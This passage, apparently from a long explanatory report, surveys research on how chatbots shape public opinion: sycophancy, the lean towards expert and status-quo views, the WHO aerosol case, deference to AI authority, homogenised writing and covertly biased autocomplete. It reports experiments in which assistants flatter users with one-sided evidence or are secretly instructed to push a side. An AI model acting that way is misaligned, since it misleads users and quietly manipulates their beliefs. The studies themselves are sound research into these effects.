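| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they became far less sure of their guesses. Someone who knows that a question is open may keep looking. In another group, whose chatbot praised them but had no instructions about examples, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which again suggests that praise matters less than the choice of evidence. However, the puzzle is abstract and nobody has a stake in the answer, whereas people hold political views more firmly and have other sources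 to compare.

### Why people need someone to object

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for use in groups, to persuade others and to judge what they say. They describe a bias towards one's own side: people readily find reasons for what they already think and seldom test those reasons hard, but are much more demanding about other people's. This bias serves people badly when they think alone, but in a discussion it divides the work efficiently, because each person makes the best case for one side and leaves the others to find its weaknesses. Loi (2026) builds on the idea that reasoning evolved for groups in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, which proposes norms for how AI systems should weigh arguments.

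A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues supports the claim about double standards. The researchers showed people their own earlier arguments as if somebody else had written them, and more than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. Discussion can also help. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a hard logic puzzle in 1998, 75 per cent of groups solved it, compared with 9 per cent of students working alone.

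An assistant that agrees with its users helps them find reasons for their side, which people already do well, but doesn't help them judge those reasons critically, which they need others for. This conclusion depends on people judging their own arguments more leniently than other people's, but not on Mercier and Sperber being right about evolution. It also depends on the assistant replacing some conversations with people. The café owner can still argue with the waitress after he has talked to a chatbot, but he may be less inclined to if the claim in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is right.

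Suppose they do argue. He says that a higher wage will force him to let people go. She replies that after the last rise he kept everyone on but cut her shifts. Both now see that hours are at issue, which neither had considered before. If each asks an agreeable chatbot instead, he gets studies that find job losses and she gets studies that find none. A survey would still find two opposing opinions in the café, and a measure of epistemic diversity would show no loss. But nothing has challenged their shared assumption that the question is only about job losses.

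Sycophancy can therefore drive people apart and still weaken debate. Zollman's stubborn scientists also held on to different views, but they kept running tests and sharing the results, which is why their disagreement was useful. (Models also have a pull towards majority and expert positions, which limits how far they will follow a user with unusual views.)

A chatbot that flatters everyone does less damage to votes and averages than one that pulls everyone towards the same wrong number. In Batista and Griffiths's model, flattery doesn't change the split of opinion, so mistakes on opposite sides still cancel out. But the group can lose the benefit of discussion. Accurate people stood out in Becker's experiments by holding firm, and they would no longer stand out this way once a chatbot had made everyone equally sure.

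### Whether users will accept disagreement

Developers can reduce sycophancy fairly simply. When Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, it agreed with users' stated views 54.8 per cent of the time instead of 71.7, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 59.6 to 81.9 per cent. Users rated this version as less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. But they rated versions instructed to be more sycophantic no higher than the default. A company therefore has little to gain from making a model more sycophantic, even if making it less sycophantic would lower its user ratings.

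An AI system that disagrees with its users may lose only a little of their approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to come back, even though the alternative was outright disapproval. People also take in objections they don't enjoy. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people less certain even though they thought those chatbots were biased. But participants in that study consistently chose the chatbot that agreed with them, so a system that disagrees may still lose users who can switch products.

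Users can recognise sycophancy when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, which means that a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95 per cent of the time. Uncritical agreement and fawning were much stronger signs of sycophancy than an excited tone. One-sided facts are probably harder to spot, because a user who sees only the studies that support his view cannot tell from the answer that others exist.

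## Whether it helps when AI systems favour majority and expert views

Chatbots flatter their users, but they also tend to favour majority, official, expert or existing positions whoever is asking. Because of this majority lean, someone who tells a chatbot that vaccines cause autism will usually get a polite correction. Supporters think the lean gives everyone a patient tutor with expert knowledge. Critics fear that a society that hears the accepted view everywhere will take longer to notice when that view is wrong. The majority lean combines at least four tendencies, which have different causes and sometimes conflict, though both sides often treat it as one.

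### Four positions a chatbot can favour

In early 2021, the US Congress was considering raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour from $7.25, where it had been since 2009. The Pew Research Center found that 62 per cent of Americans supported the increase. Economists disagreed about how many jobs it would eliminate. The Congressional Budget Office, the government's official forecaster, estimated that it would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty.

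| A chatbot that favours | Would probably have presented the $15 wage as | Main causes of the lean |
|---|---|---|
| What most people think | A popular and sensible step | Frequent claims in the training text, raters' tastes |
| What experts think | An open dispute about jobs | Choice of sources, tests based on expert answers |
| What is official | A trade-off, with the Budget Office's numbers | Safety rules, searches that return government pages |
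| What already exists | A risky change | Text that describes and defends current arrangements |

Language models start to favour majority views when they are trained to predict text, because they learn common claims best. Preference tuning can then make common answers even more common. But this majority consists of people who write, and their views may differ from the public's. Models also tend to follow a majority when a user describes one. In 2024, Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues adapted psychologists' conformity experiments for language models. Every model they tested tended to move towards the answer that most others had supposedly given, whether or not it was correct, and models conformed more when they were less certain.

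Models can also misjudge what the public thinks. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that models overestimated concern about climate change among unconcerned groups and underestimated it among concerned groups. An official who relied on such a model to understand public opinion would see less disagreement than there is.

The tendency to favour expert views comes more from developers' choices. Many developers filter web text for quality and give extra weight to encyclopaedias, books and academic papers. They also compare models using tests with answer keys from specialists, so a model that agrees with the textbooks scores higher.

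Rules about sensitive subjects favour official positions. During the 2024 US election, when people asked ChatGPT how to vote, OpenAI had it send them to a website run by state election officials. That is hard to fault, because officials decide where the polling stations are. Deferring to officials on scientific questions is riskier, as YouTube did in 2020 when it banned videos that contradicted the World Health Organization about COVID-19.

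A developer may instead tell a model to present both sides of a political dispute without choosing between them. Readers may then assume that the truth lies somewhere in the middle, although the middle depends on which two sides the model presents.

The lean towards existing arrangements probably has several causes. A law in force comes with official justifications, guidance and court rulings, whereas an untried policy may be described in only a few proposals. Models may also pick up people's preference for leaving things as they are, which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated in 1988. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their experiments with simulated people, who had to divide a budget between highways and car safety and favoured whichever division the question described as the current one.

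### Existing plans and new ones

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo measured this lean in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes their method. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas in which cutting emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and described each plan once as new and once as already in force. Six chatbots answered every version, giving 28,800 responses. Another model classified each one as "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear".

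The chatbots advised going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Describing the plan as existing rather than new therefore changed the advice in at least 36 of every 100 dilemmas. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against introducing the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

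Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the existing policy, but ScholarPeer explains that this figure is a ratio of odds and that the rate itself only doubled. The models favoured existing policies whether those policies helped or harmed the climate, so this isn't a political slant in the usual sense. A chatbot with this bias might defend a carbon tax in a country that has one and advise a neighbouring country against introducing one. Switching to another chatbot would not help much, since differences between models accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation in the answers.

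Some preference for existing policies is reasonable. People have made plans around them, change has costs, and the fact that a government adopted a policy is weak evidence in its favour. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says this preference might be very good for subjects such as proven medical advice, and the researchers do not want developers to remove it entirely.

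Part of the result may also have a simpler cause. In the turbine example, "no" keeps things as they are in both versions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which models were more inclined than people to answer "no" and to recommend doing nothing. Either tendency could be mistaken for a preference for existing policy. A minister who asks a chatbot whether to introduce a policy would get much the same advice whatever the cause.

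The researchers also asked the chatbots for everyday advice. The answers on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the lean. Oddly, though, in almost every region the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people there were already buying them. The researchers suggest that the training text may be out of date. If so, the models favour what was normal when people wrote it, and their advice could keep reflecting a society's old opinions after those opinions have changed.

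### The case for spreading expert opinion

The best-known case for AI systems favouring majority and expert views is *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Dan Williams. He argues that social media helped populism by letting voters see and organise around views that editors and officials had kept out of public debate, including conspiracy theories and quack science. He calls social media a "democratising technology" and language models a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

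According to Hvylya, a news site that summarises the essay, Williams gives two main reasons. First, AI companies compete to build the most intelligent and accurate system, so they have a commercial reason to follow the evidence, whereas social media companies profit from whatever holds people's attention. Second, chatbots explain things in a way that few experts can. They answer a person's own questions, however odd, and any number of follow-ups, without making anyone feel stupid for asking. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that Williams also compares chatbots to the expert bodies that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials.

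The commercial argument is the weaker of the two, because companies also compete to please their users, as the GPT-4o episode showed. Williams expects chatbots to matter only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

The strongest evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.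 Belief in real conspiracies did not fall significantly, which suggests that people were responding to evidence and not just to fluent argument.

But the researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds, so the experiment does not show what a chatbot does when a believer asks it about something else. The effect also may not hold for every subject. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* summarises Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT had small, inconsistent effects on climate sceptics that tended to fade.

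*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is more informative about ordinary use. The institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. It also ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people rated true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of those topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

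Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, and the changes were almost exactly the same size with chatbots as with search. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. The result is good evidence that chatbots do not leave voters misinformed, at least after short sessions with the models of the time. But chatbots did no better than search, and the trials did not compare them with social media, which is the comparison Williams's argument depends on. The trials also did not measure how varied people's knowledge was afterwards, which matters even when the answers are accurate.

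### Whether chatbots make opinion more moderate

A few weeks after Williams's essay appeared, John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He found that every chatbot he tested pulled people away from the most extreme positions, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models towards the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

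James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, points out in UnHerd (2026) that no real people took part in these conversations. By his account, Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot answer of 5 would move a user at 0 to 1 and a user at 10 to 9. Much of the depolarisation therefore comes from the formula, which brings opinions a fifth closer together whenever the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, wherever that answer lies on the scale.

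Rosen-Birch also accuses the column of ignoring sycophancy, which is less fair. Burn-Murdoch reports that the pull away from the extremes remained, on average, when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. His analysis is useful evidence about where chatbots' answers lie and how much they vary with the user, but can't show how much people change their minds.

Even the answers may be less moderate than they look. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues had 31 models vote on congressional bills and Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from the same election survey. On the main divide between the parties in Congress, the models came out in the middle. But on single issues, the same model could be further left than committed Democrats or further right than committed Republicans,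 and these extreme positions cancelled out in the average. On the survey questions, the models were closer to Democrats than to the average voter.

People usually ask about one issue at a time, so they get a model's view on that issue rather than its average across issues. In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues found that voters who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. The test of the models' own views was artificial, though, because the models had to answer as a voter, judge or legislator and pick a single option. A chatbot with room to explain might have set out both sides.

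Moderation is also a poor substitute for accuracy. In the United States of the 1850s, a moderate position on slavery was to stop it spreading and leave it alone where it existed. On factual questions, either party can move the midpoint between their claims by exaggerating. Chatbots' rejection of vaccine myths supports Williams's argument better than their centrism does, because the evidence against those myths is overwhelming.

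### A comparison with citizens who deliberate

To judge whether a chatbot's influence on politics is good, researchers need a standard that doesn't assume one party is right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then give their views again. If talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as these polls do, Hewitt and colleagues regard that as initial evidence that the influence is legitimate.

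The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 topics with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy with the chatbot said it had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average changes tended to match those in the deliberative polls, while the travel conversations showed no such match. This is the best support so far for the claim that chatbots inform people rather than merely sway them, although chatbots could produce the same changes by different means. Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard, because experts choose the briefing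 material, and any blind spot they share with the chatbots would count in the chatbots' favour. *AI and Democratic Publics* calls small citizens' assemblies "lossy representations" of the public, meaning that they lose some of the detail.

The result for polarisation was less encouraging. Deliberation had brought people's opinions closer together, but after the chatbot conversations they were slightly further apart. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbots may not have caused this, since the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed after deliberation and did not change after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be the reason, but did not test this.

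This counts against the hope that chatbots will bring a divided public together, which Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* traces to the journalist Dylan Matthews. It also counts against the fear that everyone who talks to a chatbot will come away with the same opinion. But people can keep all their differences and still pick up the same error. If a chatbot raises everyone's estimate by five, the estimates are as far apart as before, but they now share any error in that change.

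The study found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects on opinion, even though users liked some models much more than others. With only about 43 people for each pairing of model and topic, it could have missed moderate differences. Still, switching to another chatbot may not give a user a different political influence.

### When the experts were wrong about the air

On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, and through contaminated surfaces. It advised people to wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart.

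Scientists who study aerosols, the fine particles that float in air, thought this was wrong. Earlier that month, 53 of the 61 people at a choir practice in Washington state had developed confirmed or probable COVID-19, which was hard to explain by large droplets alone. In early April, a group led by the physicist Lidia Morawska pressed the WHO to take airborne spread seriously. In July, she and Donald Milton published an appeal supported by 239 scientists. The WHO then accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but did not plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021.

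The mistake came partly from many medical texts repeating for decades that only particles smaller than 5 micrometres stay in the air, while physicists put the limit nearer 100. In 2021, Katherine Randall and colleagues traced the smaller figure to a confusion with the size of particles that reach deep into the lungs, which matters for tuberculosis. A language model would learn such a claim very well, because it appeared often in respectable sources and almost nobody disputed it.

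If a head teacher had asked a modern chatbot in April 2020 whether to open the classroom windows, it would probably have followed the WHO's advice and told them to concentrate on handwashing and distance. A chatbot that favoured official positions would have given this answer. So would one that favoured existing practice, because hospitals had built their infection control around droplets, and probably one that favoured the most common claims online. If the chatbot favoured expert views, its answer would have depended on which experts it counted, because most infection-control specialists supported the WHO, while the people who understood how particles move through a room were largely in other fields.

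In *The more we embed today's norms into these systems*, Doug Belshaw imagines that an AI trained on Victorian text might similarly have discouraged Darwin from publishing. But in 2020, for each dissenter like Morawska who was right, many people claimed that phone masts caused Covid-19 or that bleach cured it, and the same chatbot would have been right to contradict them.

Siding with dissenters is usually a bad policy, as a rough calculation shows. If the prevailing expert view is right on 95 of 100 disputed questions, a chatbot that always adopts it makes 5 mistakes. A chatbot that sides with the dissenters on 10 of those questions, chosen at random, makes 14 on average. It would do better than the experts only if the dissenters were right on more than half of the questions it chose, and on average they are right on only one in twenty.

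Experts are sometimes wrong together, so a chatbot has good reason to report serious objections to their conclusions, though not to reject those conclusions. It could have told the head teacher that the WHO did not consider the virus airborne, that several aerosol scientists disagreed because of outbreaks like the one in the choir, and that opening a window was easy. This answer would have presented the official view as more likely while still letting the teacher act on the chance that it was wrong.

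The studies of models' lean towards majority views provide little evidence about whether chatbots give answers like this. They recorded which option a model chose or what people believed afterwards, but not whether anyone had heard the best objection. The critics' claim that chatbots hide dissent rests more on evidence, such as the King's College London study of answers about climate change and poverty, that models leave out less common ideas.

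It is also unclear how much the correction would have slowed if chatbots had left out the aerosol scientists' view. Morawska and her colleagues had their own measurements and could publish in journals, so they did not need the public to find them through a chatbot. The delay would have come from people such as hospital managers, reporters and officials, if they had asked a chatbot whether the aerosol scientists deserved a hearing and it had told them that the question was settled. Once the WHO changed its advice, though, a chatbot that searched the web could have passed on the change within days. Many businesses were still scrubbing surfaces a year after the choir practice.

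Wynes suggests that people who want advice should ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This is sensible for anyone who suspects there is such a case, but a head teacher who had just read that the virus was not airborne would have had little reason to ask about opening the windows.

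## How relying on AI changes what people think and write

A head teacher who keeps her windows shut because a chatbot repeated the WHO's advice is trusting a claim she cannot check. People routinely trust doctors, mechanics and newspapers in the same way, so this can't be a loss of autonomy in itself. Philosophers have long argued about when it becomes one. More recently, experimenters have begun to measure how relying on AI systems affects what people write, what opinions they hold and how they check claims.

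### When trusting a source costs autonomy

In a 1985 paper, the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. None of them knew enough to have done all the work, so each could believe the result only by trusting the others. Hardwig concluded that even experts depend on other experts, and that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

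In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that people should believe what an authority believes if they conscientiously judge that doing so will lead them to the truth more often than working it out themselves. She holds that the authority's view should then replace their own reasons on that question, rather than be weighed alongside them.

Users often get more answers right by deferring to a chatbot that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those. If the user always defers, she gets 90 right. If she goes with her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80. Overruling the chatbot helps only where she has some particular sign that it is wrong.

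Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all her own reasons cannot recognise such a sign, and so will believe the authority even if it announces something absurd. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose arguments a person weighs along with her own. Zagzebski's believer can still withdraw her trust if the authority lets her down, but to find out that it has, she needs some experience or source that doesn't depend on the authority.

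Researchers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority at all. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that language models form no beliefs about the world. It describes human judgement as slow and biased, but argues that the world, other people and institutions keep challenging its errors. Marchal and colleagues think a system can justify trust without understanding anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They would require it to demonstrate its competence and give answers that others can test and, if mistaken, disprove. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that a lack of beliefs and intentions does not disqualify an AI system from being an authority.

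Reliability does seem to matter more than belief, since people accept a thermometer's readings even though it has no beliefs. But a thermometer measures only temperature, and anyone can check it against another. A chatbot answers questions about tax, ulcers and the Falklands War in the same assured tone, and its accuracy on one subject may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. That tone misleads people. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that users overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers and trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

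Deferring to a chatbot reduces a user's autonomy when she could no longer tell if the chatbot got worse, or when she doesn't realise how much it influences her.

### Sensible for each person, costly for the group

Suppose a million people are like the user who answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone and 90 with the chatbot. On each of the ten questions the chatbot gets wrong, about 700,000 people would have been right without it. If everyone defers to the chatbot, nobody is right on those ten, although each person has fewer wrong beliefs than before. Real users would lose fewer correct answers, because questions a chatbot gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

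Checking a source independently resembles a free-rider problem. Everyone benefits if some people do it, but each person is usually better off leaving it to someone else.

People could defer to others in what they believe and still report what they would have thought on their own. Journals work partly like this when they ask reviewers for separate opinions on a paper. But a chatbot user who asks before forming a view has no separate opinion to report. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models reduce what the philosopher José Medina calls epistemic friction, the resistance between different viewpoints that exposes gaps in the prevailing one. She argues that AI smooths over disagreements in communication and so removes occasions for people to clarify what they mean. Her argument is philosophical, and experiments are needed to test whether people's writing and opinions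 become more alike.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment on how AI affects people's ideas, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story on a set subject, such as an adventure in the jungle. Some wrote unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

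Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by about 8 per cent and for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, by 9 per cent. Writers who had scored poorly on a creativity test gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were up to 10.7 per cent more alike, on a measure based on embeddings.

Those writers all drew their ideas from the same model, and *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes them as anchoring on the model's suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that AI systems playing different characters can reduce this homogenization. If so, the sameness comes more from a shared source of ideas than from AI itself, and a human tutor who gave the whole group the same tips might have had a similar effect.

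Vishakh Padmakumar and He He studied argumentative essays, which are closer to public debate than stories are. Participants wrote with GPT-3, with a preference-tuned version of it, or with no help. Only the tuned version made the essays significantly less varied. The reduction came from the text that the model supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied. This suggests that the participants' own thinking had not narrowed, at least by the end of the essay.

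AI suggestions can also erase differences between groups of writers. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. An illustration in the paper shows an assistant completing a sentence about the writer's favourite celebrity with "Sylvester Stallone". With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more Western in both content and style. The assistant also saved the Americans more time than the Indians, so an Indian writer has to accept more text that doesn't fit to save as much time.

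*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. When an assistant keeps suggesting text, writers search their own memories less and spend more effort judging and developing the suggestions. Suppose the café owner starts typing a comment about the minimum wage. Unaided, he might have remembered the winter he cut everyone's shifts. If the assistant first suggests a sentence about job losses, he considers whether he agrees with it. He may reject it and write something thoughtful about jobs, but he never thinks of the shifts he cut.

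Overall, the experiments suggest that using AI reduces the variety of ideas, though not uniformly. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that people working with AI were somewhat more creative than people working alone (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86). It describes this loss of diversity as happening "in some settings", and the results on creativity varied greatly between studies.

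Less varied ideas can also be better. *One Tool, One Taste?* cites a contest by Léonard Boussioux and colleagues in which people without AI proposed more novel solutions, while solutions produced with AI scored higher on feasibility and value. A city council that needs one workable bus timetable might reasonably prefer the AI-assisted ideas, but a council that has run out of workable ideas would need the more novel ones.

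### Opinions that move as people type

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to join an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

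In the unaided group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good for society. The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds of such a sentence, which would bring the share to about 44 per cent. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Haste explained part of this, since the people who finished fastest were the most affected. But those who spent four to six minutes on the task were also influenced, and participants on average wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

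Their stated opinions also changed. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. Only 10 per cent of people whose views the assistant supported, and 30 per cent of those whose views it contradicted, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. AI suggestions in favour of testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A separate group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information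 can't be the whole explanation.

People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. Neither mechanism easily explains why opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggestions. Those participants had probably disagreed with the assistant more than most, so it is hard to attribute their shift to which people chose to decline suggestions. They may have had the AI's arguments in mind when they answered the survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

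The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's views changed. They warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

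Mistaking an assistant's argument for one's own is a clearer loss of autonomy than the deference Zagzebski describes. People who defer in her sense know whose word they are taking and why, while people who think the assistant's argument is their own have no reason to ask whether the assistant is trustworthy.

But these assistants were much more one-sided than ordinary ones. Jakesch and colleagues found that a model given a single hidden instruction still followed people who argued strongly for the other side. To keep the model arguing for its assigned side, the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before each person's latest sentence. Their experiment therefore shows what a company or government could do with a writing assistant. An ordinary assistant would more often have helped people say what they already thought.

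The best evidence on the effect of ordinary AI output comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. The accounts were all factually accurate and came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The GPT-4o accounts had its default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative one. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

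| Experiment | What the AI provided | Average shift towards the AI's slant |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggestions built to favour one side | Nearly 0.5 points out of 5 |
| Shu and colleagues | History with a liberal framing | 0.21 points out of 5 |
| Shu and colleagues | History with a conservative framing | 0.11 points out of 5 |
| Shu and colleagues | History with the default framing | 0.10 points out of 5 |

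The default framing moved the average from 3.47 to 3.57. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. They found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberal, moderate or conservative readers when they analysed each group separately, and a further test gave moderate support for there being no effect. The evidence for an effect of default summaries is therefore fairly weak.

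Wikipedia is also a single source that millions of people share. A reader who switches from it to GPT-4o swaps one shared account for another, so the experiment measures a difference in slant but can't show whether the public's views become more alike.

AI editing can also change the opinion a person publishes without changing the one they hold. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that several popular families of language models introduced a consistent slant when asked to edit people's writing on contested topics. A writer who only wants a tidier post may not notice the slant, and her readers never see the original.

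### Accepting a wrong answer

Errors last longest when people fail to catch them despite having the means to. A 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with 758 management consultants doing realistic work. One task asked them to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed it so that GPT-4 was likely to give a wrong answer, which consultants could correct by reading the interview notes carefully. About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with between 60 and 70 per cent of those who used GPT-4. On other tasks, which suited the model, AI improved the speed and quality of the consultants' work.

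Most of the consultants who used AI still reached the right answer, so they were not accepting its output blindly. Neither were the people in a simpler experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed, so they almost never changed a wrong answer that the AI shared.

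People also overrule AI systems when they shouldn't. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and to improve performance when the person was. Zagzebski's advice would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second, and the people in these experiments evidently had trouble telling which case they were in.

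### Science as a test case

Scientists have more reason than most people to check what they are told, and they leave a public record of what they chose to study. In their paper warning of "monocultures of knowing", Messeri and Crockett argued that AI can create illusions of understanding when scientists use it to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data or judge other scientists' work. Scientists may think they understand a subject better than they do, or assume that the AI's output reflects no particular standpoint. They may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test.

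Suppose economists have excellent digital records of who was employed but poor records of how many hours they worked. AI tools would speed up research on job losses but not research on hours. Each economist could sensibly choose the faster project, and the literature would come to consist largely of studies of job losses.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, examines 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 per cent narrower than other papers did, measured by how widely their embeddings spread out. Papers that built on the same AI study also engaged with one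 another 22 per cent less than papers that built on the same non-AI study.

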